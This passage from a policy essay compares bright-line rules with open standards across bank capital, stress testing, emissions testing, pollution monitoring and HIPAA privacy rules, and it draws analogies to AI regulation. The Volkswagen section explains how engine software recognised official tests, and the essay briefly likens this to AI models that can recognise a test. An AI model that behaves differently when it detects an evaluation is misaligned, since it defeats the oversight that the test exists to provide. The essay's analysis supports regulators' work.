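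Some numerical tests are harder to avoid than the one for leases. American tax law penalizes companies that move their legal headquarters abroad unless they have "substantial business activities" in the new country. According to Raskolnikov, officials took ten years and three attempts to interpret the phrase. They began with a list of factors and a safe harbor, then tried a list of factors alone, and finally required 25% of the company's employees, pay, assets and income to be in the new country. A company can lower a lease from 90% to 89% with a small change to the contract, but it has to move a large part of its business to meet the 25% test.

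### When banks supply the numbers

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with capital, mainly money from shareholders, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. In 1988 the Basel Committee, in which central banks and supervisors agree on international minimums, set a simple rule. A bank needed capital equal to 8% of its assets after weighting them by risk, and almost every loan to a company had the same weight of 100%. A €100 million loan to a company therefore required €8 million of capital whether the borrower was thriving or close to bankruptcy. The rule gave banks a reason to prefer riskier borrowers, whose loans earned more interest but required no more capital.

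Basel II, published in 2004, tried to fix this. A bank could ask its supervisor for permission to estimate each borrower's chance of default with its own models and put the result into an official formula. For a loan of €100 million to a large company, with the standard assumptions of a two-and-a-half-year term and a 45% loss in a default, the formula gives:

| Bank's estimate of the chance of default within a year | Capital required |
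|---|---|
| 2% | €9.2 million |
| 1% | €7.4 million |
| 0.5% | €5.6 million |
| 0.25% | €4.0 million |

The Basel internal ratings-based formula for bank capital is a bright-line rule, but it relies on the bank's own estimate of how likely a borrower is to default. A bank that lowers this estimate from 1% to 0.5% needs about a quarter less capital for the same corporate loan.

Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied what German banks did with this power in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2016). The banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under both systems during the same period. The banks' models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Loans made under the new system defaulted more often than those made under the old one, yet required less capital.

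Models built honestly might also have missed a recession, but the banks charged higher interest on the loans made under the new system, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier than their official estimates implied. The large banks that adopted the models also expanded their lending at the expense of smaller banks that did not. That fits the idea that complicated rules favor firms big enough to spread the fixed cost of compliance, although lower capital requirements also gave the large banks an advantage.

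In *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012), Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England argued for much simpler banking rules. The Basel agreement had grown from 30 pages in 1988 to 347 in 2004. Haldane and Madouros studied about 100 of the world's largest banks, using data from the end of 2006, before the financial crisis. The banks that later failed had significantly less equity relative to total assets than the ones that survived. The official capital ratio, which weighted assets by risk, did not reliably distinguish the two groups.

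A simple ratio has its own weaknesses. It treats a government bond and a speculative property loan alike, so a bank subject to it can profit by replacing the bond with the loan. Banks can also manipulate it. Lehman used Repo 105 to improve its reported leverage, which is a simple ratio of this kind, while its actual debts stayed the same. The evidence from 2006 also comes from a time when most regulators did not enforce a simple ratio, so banks had less reason to manipulate it.

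The Basel Committee eventually combined fixed limits with banks' own risk models. It added a minimum ratio of capital to total exposure, and in 2017 it limited how much a bank could gain from using its own models. Under the 2017 limit, a bank's risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what they would be under the committee's standard weights. Optimistic estimates can still reduce the capital a bank must hold, but only until its risk-weighted assets reach the 72.5% limit.

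### Northern Rock and the case against open principles

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) relied heavily on broad principles before the crisis. One required a firm to "maintain adequate financial resources", and FSA supervisors had to decide what was adequate for each bank.

Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, grew quickly by borrowing in financial markets and selling bundles of its mortgages to investors. Customers' deposits supplied 63% of its funding in 1997 but only 22% in 2006. When those markets froze in August 2007, the bank could not replace the funding they had provided. In September, depositors queued to withdraw their savings in the first run on a British bank for more than a century. The government nationalized Northern Rock in February 2008.

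The FSA's internal auditors published a critical review the next month. Supervisors had let the time between full assessments of Northern Rock stretch to three years and had given it no program for fixing problems. Staff turnover was high and senior managers had paid too little attention. The auditors could not give an assurance that the FSA had properly applied its own framework to the bank. The House of Commons Treasury Committee, in *The Run on the Rock* (2008), called the bank's directors the "principal authors" of its difficulties but also found that the FSA had systematically failed in its duty.

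These reviews blamed the FSA's supervision more than the wording of its principles. The FSA could have decided that resources were not "adequate" if they depended on markets staying open, but it did not make Northern Rock act on that view. An open standard lets a regulator respond to a danger that no rule anticipated, but if the regulator doesn't do so, only the firm's own judgment is left. A developer that expected a passive regulator might therefore prefer an open standard to a strict rule.

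In June 2007 the FSA also let Northern Rock use internal models under Basel II, which lowered the bank's capital requirement. In July the bank announced a 30% increase in its interim dividend. Hector Sants, who became the FSA's chief executive that summer, later concluded that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles". The FSA switched to more intrusive supervision, and Parliament replaced the agency with two new regulators in 2013.

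### The fight over the Fed's stress-test models

The US Federal Reserve used a stress test whose details banks could not fully see. Each year it estimates how much capital every large bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. The test began in 2009 as an emergency measure to restore confidence in 19 financial institutions. Regulators told ten of them to raise $75 billion between them, and nine raised their share privately within six months, according to *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) by Michael Barr, a Fed governor who worked at the Treasury in 2009.

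Since 2020, the result has directly set part of each bank's capital requirement, called the stress capital buffer. The Fed adds a year's planned dividends to the largest projected fall in the bank's capital ratio, and the buffer can't be lower than 2.5%. Suppose a bank has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets and a capital ratio of 12%. If the models project a low point of 9% and the bank plans dividends equal to 0.5% of those assets, its buffer is 3.5%, or $35 billion. If the models projected a low point of 10% instead, the buffer would be $25 billion, so the bank has a strong financial incentive to learn what moves the projection by one percentage point.

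The Fed published descriptions of its models and some of the loss rates they produced, but not the full equations. Barr compared full disclosure to handing out exam questions in advance. In the late 2010s, some banks bought short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. Investors thought such a recession very unlikely, so the contracts were cheap, and buying them cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real downturn, the contracts would have become too expensive to renew. Barr also pointed to the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, whose stress test became formulaic and failed to detect the growing danger before 2008.

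Banks objected strongly to the secrecy of the Fed's stress test models. A bank chose its loans and trading positions first and learned the resulting requirement afterwards, so the test worked much like an open standard even though the Fed calculated the result with equations. Hintze (2026) wrote that banks thought the models produced volatile and sometimes unjust results. According to a statement in Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*, hidden and flawed models made credit scarcer and more expensive. The models could also be wrong. Goldman Sachs appealed its result in 2024, and the Fed cut the bank's buffer from 6.4% to 6.2%.

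The Fed announced on December 23, 2024, that it would propose changes. The next day, the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, announced that it and other groups were suing, according to a document from the Senate Banking Committee. They argued that the Fed should publish its proposed models and scenarios for public comment, as agencies normally do with regulations.

The Fed largely gave the banks what they wanted. On October 24, 2025, it issued two proposals, one on its stress test models and procedures and the other on the 2026 scenarios, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025). The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) covered 21 component models and included their equations, variables and coefficients. Under the proposal, the Fed would publish full documentation of the models each year,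 ask for comments on the scenarios and on any important change to the models, and answer substantive comments on a change before making it. The Fed also asked whether it should write the models into its regulations.

The Federal Reserve expected several benefits. Banks could predict the capital cost of a new line of business, plan better and perhaps lend more. Academics and analysts could find mistakes. The public would also have more reason to believe that officials had not adjusted the models to get the result they wanted.

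But the same document concedes much of Barr's case. It accepts that banks could more easily arrange their holdings to minimize capital, letting risks build up where the models underestimate them. Banks might also copy the Fed's models into their own risk management and then all overlook the same dangers, a problem economists call "model monoculture". And because each important change would need public comment, the Fed might stick to simpler, less controversial models and react to new risks more slowly.

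One proposed safeguard was to test each bank's balance sheet as it stood on September 30, before the Fed published that year's draft scenarios, instead of December 31, so that banks could not rearrange their holdings to suit the scenarios. The drawback is that the test would use a balance sheet three months older. The change would also do little to stop banks from exploiting the models, because a bank that knows their weak points can build its portfolio around them well before September.

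In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) explained his vote against the package. He calculated that the new models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised banks' projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, or $115 billion, in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Fed expected a new model of banks' revenue to offset most of this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model would rely on the industry's own estimates, which banks would have a reason to make more optimistic. He also expected the comments to create a "one-way ratchet", with banks objecting to every assumption that raised their requirements and staying silent about those that were too lenient.

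In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) froze banks' existing capital buffers until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that took the comments into account. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, arguing that the stagnation he had predicted was already happening, since banks would hold capital against outdated measures of their risk. That June, large banks' combined capital fell by less in the stress test than in any year since the 2020 reform (Campbell, 2026, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*), but the result didn't change any bank's buffer.

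The Fed voted six to one to adopt the final rules on September 30, 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). They closely follow the 2025 proposals. From 2028, the Fed will also average each bank's two most recent results (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn). If a bank's results alternated between 3% and 5%, its buffer would stay at 4%. The Fed expects its changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level.

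Banks' trade groups welcomed the rules, which give banks a more predictable requirement and a regular chance to argue about how the Fed calculates it. This outcome fits both the certainty and influence explanations. The final rules came after the June test, so the record sums that large banks paid to shareholders following that test aren't evidence about the rules. The first real evidence will be whether banks shift toward assets that receive lenient treatment under the published models.

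Barr had proposed a different solution, in which the Fed would separate the stress test from capital requirements, set those requirements through published regulations, and raise them enough to replace what the test had added. The legal case for publishing the stress-test models would then disappear, and the Fed could keep changing the test to look for new dangers. Banks would know how much capital they needed without knowing what the next test would cover. Barr acknowledged that a general formula fits each bank's risks less closely, so he would have let the Fed impose individual requirements in exceptional cases. Regulators who test frontier AI models may face a similar choice about how much to reveal.

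## What happened in environmental regulation?

Car regulators publish their emissions tests in full. The main American test lasts 1,877 seconds, covers 11.04 miles, and prescribes a speed for every moment. The car runs on rollers in a laboratory while instruments analyze its exhaust. Any competent laboratory can repeat the test, and a manufacturer can find out before selling a car whether it will pass. This is about as clear as a bright-line rule can be, but a manufacturer can also program a car to recognize the test.

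### How Volkswagen passed

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. Measures that reduce these gases can make the engine burn more fuel or produce more soot, which wears out the car's soot filter. Volkswagen avoided the trade-off by giving its diesels two sets of engine settings, a clean one for laboratory tests and another for the road.

*How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, uses an analysis of the engine software to explain how it detected emissions tests. When the car started, the software checked whether temperatures and air pressure were within the range of a laboratory test. Most real trips passed this check too, so the car began in its clean mode. The software then tracked the distance traveled over time and compared it with the minimum and maximum for each official test. A car that had gone 20 miles in half an hour could not be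 on the 11-mile test. Once the trip no longer matched any stored test profile (some versions had seven), the software switched to the road settings. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

The detection didn't have to be very accurate, because if the software misclassified a slow trip across town as a test, the car just ran cleanly for longer. General Motors had used a much cruder method in its Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Laboratories then tested cars with the air conditioning off, and the Cadillacs' engines switched to a dirtier fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on. The company paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

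Road tests exposed Volkswagen's emissions fraud. Engineers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit by 15 to 35 times and another by 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly complied. These results led the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and California's regulator to demand an explanation, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. Automotive Fleet's *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs* (2015) reported that the first violation notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software used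 in the deception, and the affair cost Volkswagen more than $30 billion.

Volkswagen's cars had met the numerical limit in the laboratory, but the company broke a separate ban on defeat devices, which weaken emission controls in conditions that drivers can "reasonably be expected" to meet in normal use. That wording is closer to an open standard. Like the duty not to mislead investors in the Lehman case, it covered conduct that the precise test missed. But American dealers had been selling the cars since the 2009 model year, and the ban had no effect until somebody measured the exhaust outside the laboratory.

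### The same words in Europe

European and American law defined defeat devices in much the same way, and ICCT (2016) describes their conditions for exemptions as effectively identical. The two systems differed mainly in what manufacturers had to disclose and how the authorities could punish them. Applicants in the United States had to list and justify every device that altered the emission controls.

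After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models in real driving. About 90% exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the limit, according to an article from the University of Michigan. Most of the manufacturers had not hidden their devices. They argued that the devices were exempt because they protected the engine from damage.

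Whether a device is needed to protect an engine is a matter of judgment. For years nobody with authority made that judgment, so manufacturers interpreted the exemption themselves, and did so generously. In December 2020, the EU's Court of Justice limited the exemption to sudden and exceptional damage, which excluded ordinary wear. In 2022, when many of the cars were a decade old, it rejected software that fully applied one emission control only between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius, because much of Europe is colder than that for much of the year.

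The wording was so similar that it can't explain why the United States punished Volkswagen much more severely than Europe punished its own manufacturers. Disclosure duties, penalties and officials' willingness to use them are better explanations. Diesels also made up more than half of the European car market, which gave governments a reason to be lenient.

### A gap that broke no law

Official fuel consumption figures in Europe were inaccurate even without hidden software, because the laboratory test used until 2017 gave manufacturers a lot of leeway. They could use a specially prepared car with low-friction tires, run the test near the warm end of the permitted temperature range, start with a full battery they didn't have to recharge, and declare a result up to 4% below what they measured.

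The ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* reports compared official fuel-use figures with data from hundreds of thousands of drivers and company cars. Real fuel use exceeded the official figure by about 9% for cars sold in 2001 and 42% for those sold in 2015. Over that period, the average new car's official carbon dioxide emissions fell 29%, from about 170 grams per kilometer to 120. With the gap added, real emissions fell only 8%, from about 185 grams to 170.

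Mathias Reynaert and James Sallee found in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (2021) that the gap between cars' official and actual emissions grew sharply after governments began to base taxes and binding targets on the official figure. Car buyers may not have lost much, because gaming the test was cheaper than better engineering and kept prices down. But the policy mostly reduced reported emissions rather than the actual emissions it was meant to cut.

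To control nitrogen oxides, European regulators added a road test in 2017. An engineer drives the car in real traffic with portable instruments that measure its emissions. The test allows a broad range of speeds, temperatures and altitudes, so the manufacturer can't know the exact route or conditions beforehand. On the road, new diesel models could at first emit 168 milligrams per kilometer, which is 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80. This was later cut to about 114 milligrams, or 1.43 times the limit. Roadside sensors have since recorded far lower emissions from diesels approved this way than from earlier ones. The limit was still a bright-line rule, but manufacturers could no longer design a car around one known set of conditions.

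The US EPA told manufacturers that it was adding checks for defeat devices to its own tests, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. It did not tell them what the checks would be. The same approach might help with AI models that can recognize a test.

For fuel consumption, Europe only replaced the old laboratory test with a more demanding one. The ICCT estimated that the gap between official and real-world consumption shrank to about 8% in 2018, then grew to 14% by 2022 as manufacturers adapted to the new test. European law now requires new cars to record their own fuel use, and in 2024 the European Commission reported that plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times their official figure. The official calculation assumed that drivers charged them far more often than they did.

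### Air monitors with a published calendar

American counties face a numerical limit on fine particles in the air. A county that exceeds it can lose federal highway money and must impose tougher requirements on its factories. To save money, many monitoring sites sample the air only once every six days, on dates the EPA publishes a year ahead.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) uses 13 years of satellite measurements to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days near 1,193 sites that sampled the air once every six days. The air contained 1.6% more particles on unmonitored days, which is about the difference between weekdays and weekends. The monitoring schedule is the likely cause, since no natural process runs on a six-day cycle. Zou found no such pattern near sites that sampled every day, or near monitors for hazardous pollutants that had no legal limit. When officials closed a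 six-day site, the difference there disappeared because pollution rose on the days that had been monitored.

The average understates the gap in counties with high pollution. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's particle level in the previous month had been above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic meter, and there was no gap when the level had been far below it. If a county's monitor records an average of 14.5 and the air on unmonitored days is 7% dirtier, the county appears to comply, but its true average is about 15.3.

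Factories could hardly have arranged lower pollution on monitored days by themselves, since few of them see the previous month's readings. Local governments do see the readings, and they suffer if their county fails to meet air-quality standards. Zou found that they were about 10% more likely to issue a public air-quality warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy, on monitored days. The counties with the largest gaps in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days also tended to have many wood-products factories, which often run well below capacity and can easily shift production by a day.

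Zou's results are mostly about enforcement, since the limit was the same everywhere and places with daily monitors had no gap. An inspector who applied an open standard such as "clean air" but visited only on announced days would have the same problem. Still, a sharp threshold affects when people cheat, because a county just over the line has much more to gain from one good reading than a county far below it.

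Sampling every third day nearly removed the gap. Daily sampling cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for every sixth day, so switching all 600 or so sites to daily sampling would have cost around $12 million more a year. Secret random dates would be cheaper, but the local officials who help run the monitors would have to know the dates, and they may also be able to switch a monitor off. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters in 14 metropolitan areas with signs of strategic shutdowns.

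### Who should measure, and who should choose where to look?

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. The law set clear rules for plants and auditors. An audit team needed certain qualifications, could handle at most 15 plants a year, and could lose its license for a false report. An audit firm could not work for the same plant more than three years in a row. But the auditor was still the weak point, because the plant chose and paid its own auditor.

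Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a central fund. The fee was 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work, whereas plants under the old system paid about 24,000, which usually wasn't.
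- They sent engineers to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements.

The limit for particles in smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded it, while the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the engineers placed only 19% there. Many auditors were evidently making up numbers that would attract no attention, because if plants had been aiming just below the limit, the engineers' readings would have bunched there too.

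The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some firms audited plants under both the old and new terms in the same season and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting better auditors. Average emissions at plants under the new terms then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants released cleaner wastewater.

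However, the share of plants that complied with the limits hardly changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants risked the most by reporting honestly. Plants slightly above the limit had little reason to change. The written law set a bright-line rule, but the regulator's discretion over penalties determined how plants responded to it.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, although reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began. Gujarat adopted the reforms in January 2015, according to EPIC India. Independence may be hard to maintain over a longer period. In China, where the government assigns firms to run cities' air monitors, *Strategic Capture of Monitors* found that air pollution dropped around the time a city signed other contracts with its assigned firm. This suggests a city can sometimes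 win over a monitor it didn't choose.

In the second Gujarat experiment, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), the government's own inspectors visited a randomly chosen group of plants twice as often, and the regulator had to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. A 2014 version of the paper reported that inspectors cited these plants for violations more than twice as often, but they did not find more extreme polluters or impose more of the costly penalties.

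The regulator had been choosing its targets fairly well. When it decided which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. Duflo and colleagues estimated that an inspection the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as a random one. They based this estimate on a model fitted to the experiment, not on a direct comparison. They also found that the regulator had poor information about which plants were dirty, so better monitoring would have made its discretion more useful.

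Randomly assigning auditors worked well because it removed a financial tie that gave them a reason to lie, but randomly assigning inspections worked badly because it discarded what the regulator knew about the plants. Together, the results support combining independent measurement with discretion over where to look, at least when the regulator is trying to find violators. A captured regulator could use the same discretion to avoid inspecting them.

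Neither experiment compared rules with open standards for the plants, because the pollution limits stayed the same. But the second did test a rule for the regulator, since the extra visits brought inspections up to the legal minimum. A law that sets a minimum number of checks may therefore get the checks done without much improving what they are meant to protect.

### Why old plants like new limits

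Many American pollution limits are technology-based, meaning that the regulator sets them by what the best equipment in use can achieve rather than by how much pollution is harmful. An established firm can see several advantages in this. The limit is feasible, because somebody is already meeting it. The firm pays nothing for the pollution that remains, unlike under the tax in Buchanan and Tullock's model. It also knows more than the regulator about what its equipment can do, which gives it influence over the limit.

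Such limits often apply only to new plants, or are stricter for them. Zou explains that in counties that fail the national air standards, factories planning new capacity must use the technology with the lowest possible emissions, whatever it costs. Suppose an old power plant produces electricity for $40 per megawatt-hour and a cleaner new one could produce it for $36. If the law adds $7 to the new plant's cost and nothing to the old one's, the new plant's electricity would cost $43, so nobody builds it and the old plant continues to pollute.

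*Differential Environmental Regulation* (1993), by Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue, estimated that stricter treatment of new plants had raised the average age of American utilities' equipment by about three years. It found no significant increase in emissions.

The details of a technology-based limit can also favor particular firms. The EPA's 1971 limit on sulfur dioxide from new coal plants allowed 1.2 pounds per million British thermal units, and a plant could meet it by burning low-sulfur coal from the western states. In 1979, after Congress had changed the law, the EPA added a requirement to remove 70% to 90% of the sulfur whatever coal the plant burned, which in practice meant installing a scrubber, an expensive device that washes sulfur out of the exhaust. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler argued in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981) that eastern producers of high-sulfur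 coal had joined environmentalists to obtain this requirement. The producers benefited because a plant that had to install a scrubber anyway had less reason to buy cleaner coal.

Old plants lost their lighter treatment if they underwent a major modification, but "routine maintenance" didn't count. This was an open standard, and in 1999 the federal government began suing utilities that had described large overhauls as routine. Utilities wanted a clearer test, and in 2003 the EPA wrote one. Replacing equipment with an equivalent would count as routine if it cost at most 20% as much as replacing the whole unit. A federal appeals court suspended the rule before it took effect and struck it down in 2006, because Congress had applied the law to "any physical change" that increased emissions.

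The fight over routine maintenance is one of the clearest cases of an industry preferring a bright-line rule to an open standard. But the rule was also extremely generous, so it offered utilities a weaker law as well as certainty. Similarly, in the worked example of legal uncertainty, a firm gained more from a higher limit than from a clearer one.

Lawmakers can treat existing plants more lightly under either bright-line rules or open standards, because this is a choice about whom the law covers. The EU's AI Act has a mild version, which gives providers two extra years to comply for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2, 2025. AI models go out of date much faster than power plants, so a delay for old models probably protects incumbents less.

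### Plans without limits

Some pollution laws set no limit on pollution. Under the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989, factories that use large amounts of toxic chemicals must study where they use them, look for ways to use less, and have a licensed planner certify the resulting plan, but they don't have to carry it out. This kind of management requirement seems to encourage box-ticking, or meeting the letter of a requirement without achieving its purpose.

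Lori Bennear tested whether such laws work in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007). Using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, she compared those in 14 states that adopted the laws with those elsewhere. The laws reduced toxic releases by roughly 30% from the level she would have expected without them, and plants subject to them were more likely to change their processes to create less waste. The effect faded after about six years. Perhaps plants found the cheap improvements when they made their first plans, and later found little else they wanted to do voluntarily.

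The releases in Bennear's data are the plants' own estimates, and a plant has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a fixed amount. A plant whose use drops just below that threshold disappears from the data, as though its releases had fallen to zero. In a 2008 study of Massachusetts, Bennear estimated that this could account for up to 40% of the apparent decline in releases there. The benefit of planning may therefore be smaller than it looks.

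A voluntary program in the chemical industry had worse results. Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the program, called Responsible Care, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Its members promised to follow codes of good environmental management, but at the time no outsider checked whether they did, and the trade association didn't penalize those that fell short. Members improved more slowly than similar firms outside the program. This doesn't prove that the program made them worse, since companies with poor records may have been more eager to join, but there is little evidence that it helped.

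Bennear's study is direct evidence that a planning duty can reduce harm without a numerical limit, at least for a few years. But a separate federal law already required plants in every state to report their releases to the public, so the study can't show whether planning works when nobody measures the outcome. California's SB 53 is stricter than the Massachusetts law in one way, because large AI developers have to follow the safety frameworks they publish. But it has no measure comparable to pounds of toxic chemicals released that would let outsiders see whether those frameworks had reduced the danger.

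## What happened in data protection?

The main health privacy law in the United States lets organizations choose between a bright-line rule and an open standard. Under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, a hospital can share patient records freely once it has de-identified them, which means making the patients hard to recognize. It can do this in two ways:

- Under the Safe Harbor method, the hospital removes 18 types of identifier, such as names, phone numbers, license plates and any date more precise than a year. It must also have no "actual knowledge" that something else in the data could identify a patient, as *Assessing and Minimizing Re-identification Risk in Research Data* explains.
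- Under the Expert Determination method, somebody with statistical expertise determines that the risk of identifying a patient is "very small" and documents the analysis, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *HIPAA Expert Determination De-Identification Method* (2019).

Most organizations use the list. A federal advisory committee, NCVHS (2017), called it the most common approach, and *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor* (Krzyzanowski and Manson, 2022) describes it as the de facto standard. The paper explains that the expert method is ambiguous, doesn't specify what documentation is enough, and puts a lot of pressure on the expert who certifies the data. Using the list also saves the cost of hiring an expert.

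This is better evidence of a preference for rules than a letter to a legislator, because the organizations could choose either method. But they use the expert method when the list would remove information they need. CHHS's *Appendix A*, a California agency's template for expert reviews, gives the example of a report that counts patients by county or month, which the list forbids.

Even the list is unclear in places. In the 1990s the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney bought a voter list for $20 and used birth dates, sex and five-digit ZIP codes to match voters, including the governor of Massachusetts, to supposedly anonymous hospital records. In response, the government proposed removing all locations smaller than a state. After researchers objected, it allowed the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people lived in the area covered by those digits. Krzyzanowski and Manson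 found that some researchers read this as permission to use any five-digit ZIP code with 20,000 people. Others share less than the rule allows, which makes disease maps less useful.

### How well does each method protect patients?

*The re-identification risk of Canadians from longitudinal demographics* cites research finding that about 0.04% of people have a unique combination of characteristics in data that complies with the list. That would be about 135,000 people in a file covering the whole US population. Having a unique combination doesn't mean that a person can be identified. In one test, researchers trying to re-identify patients got only 0.01% of the records right.

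Sweeney and colleagues found a much higher rate of re-identification in *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data* (2017). They used data from a study of pollution in about 50 California homes and correctly named roughly a quarter of the participants in one community. People in a small local study are easier to identify than people in a national file, and the study can contain details about their homes that are not on the list of identifiers.

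The list also works poorly for records that researchers link over time. It allows exact ages up to 89 and puts everyone older into one group. *Best Practices in Evolving Privacy Frameworks for Patient Age Data* gives the example of a patient who appears as 89 in one file and, five years later, as "90" in another. Anyone who links the two files can tell that the patient is 94.

The expert method has no comparable figure because each expert decides what "very small" means. One group of experts, preparing insurance claims for a public contest called the Heritage Health Prize, based its answer on the list and aimed for a risk no greater than under Safe Harbor. *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data* defines that risk as the number of people an attacker might identify multiplied by the chance of identifying each one. In a file of 100,000 people, the 0.04% figure gives 40 unique people,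 whom the calculation treats as certain to be identified. The experts could therefore leave 800 people exposed to a 5% risk each and have the same total. In Kaplow's terms, they used the rule to supply part of the open standard's content.

Famous re-identification attacks don't show which method is safer. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* found that most of the attacks it reviewed were on poorly prepared data, and points out that such attacks reveal little about a proper method. Organizations also tend to use the expert method for more detailed data, so a higher risk there could come from the data rather than the method.

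### Hospitals against specific security rules

The same industry has fought bright-line security rules. HIPAA's 2003 Security Rule makes some safeguards mandatory and others "addressable". Encryption is addressable, so a hospital must consider whether encrypting its records is reasonable and appropriate. If it decides that it isn't, it must document why and use an equivalent measure where reasonable.

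The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) came to think this was too flexible. In *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), HHS complained that some organizations treated addressable safeguards as optional. It cited a 2021 survey in which only half of health care security professionals said they had encrypted data in transit across their whole organization.

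HHS had also lost a court case over the regulation's wording. It had fined the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center $4.3 million after the center lost unencrypted devices containing patient data. A federal appeals court threw out the fine in 2021. The regulation called for "a mechanism" to encrypt data but didn't specify how well the mechanism had to work. The court thought that even an agreement requiring employees to encrypt their portable devices might count.

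The 2025 proposal would make almost every safeguard mandatory. Organizations would have to encrypt patient data and use multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. They would also have to scan for vulnerabilities every six months, test their defenses with simulated attacks every year, and have written procedures for restoring certain systems within 72 hours, according to HHS.

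HHS expected the changes to cost about $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four. It calculated that they would pay for themselves if they reduced the number of people affected by breaches by 7% to 16%, but it did not forecast a reduction of that size.

Health care organizations expected much higher costs than HHS did. HHS had assumed that an average organization could set up multi-factor authentication in an hour and a half, which would cost about $180 at its assumed wage. The College of Healthcare Information Management Executives replied that this estimate "strains credulity" because it left out training, changes to clinical work and integration with older systems (CHIME, 2025). The EHR Association, which represents health record software companies, estimated that a single developer would need more than 12,700 hours to comply (*The Security Snooze Button*, 2026).

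Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* reported that in December 2025 more than 100 health systems and other organizations asked HHS to withdraw the proposal. Their letter, published by AAFP (2025), called for "flexible" requirements that suited many kinds of provider. HHS has since moved the target date for a final regulation from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the rulemaking as a long-term action. In *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine suspects that HHS will adopt only some of the changes, probably the less controversial ones. The 2003 regulation, as amended, still applies.

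So health care organizations favored rules that saved them work and opposed expensive ones, as one would expect from the worked example of legal uncertainty.

They still wanted clarity, though. Several organizations and individuals who answered an HHS request for information in 2022 had asked for a single set of clear requirements. The National Rural Health Association (2025) wanted rural providers to keep the flexibility of addressable safeguards, but also wanted HHS to define terms such as "critical risk". In November 2026, the software companies objected to an overly vague proposed requirement that encryption meet "prevailing cryptographic standards". The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) argued that companies would have to guess what this meant, and asked HHS to name particular guidelines. Its preferred guidelines come from a partnership between government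 and industry, so naming them would give the industry more influence as well as more certainty.

### Two fights over "reasonable" security

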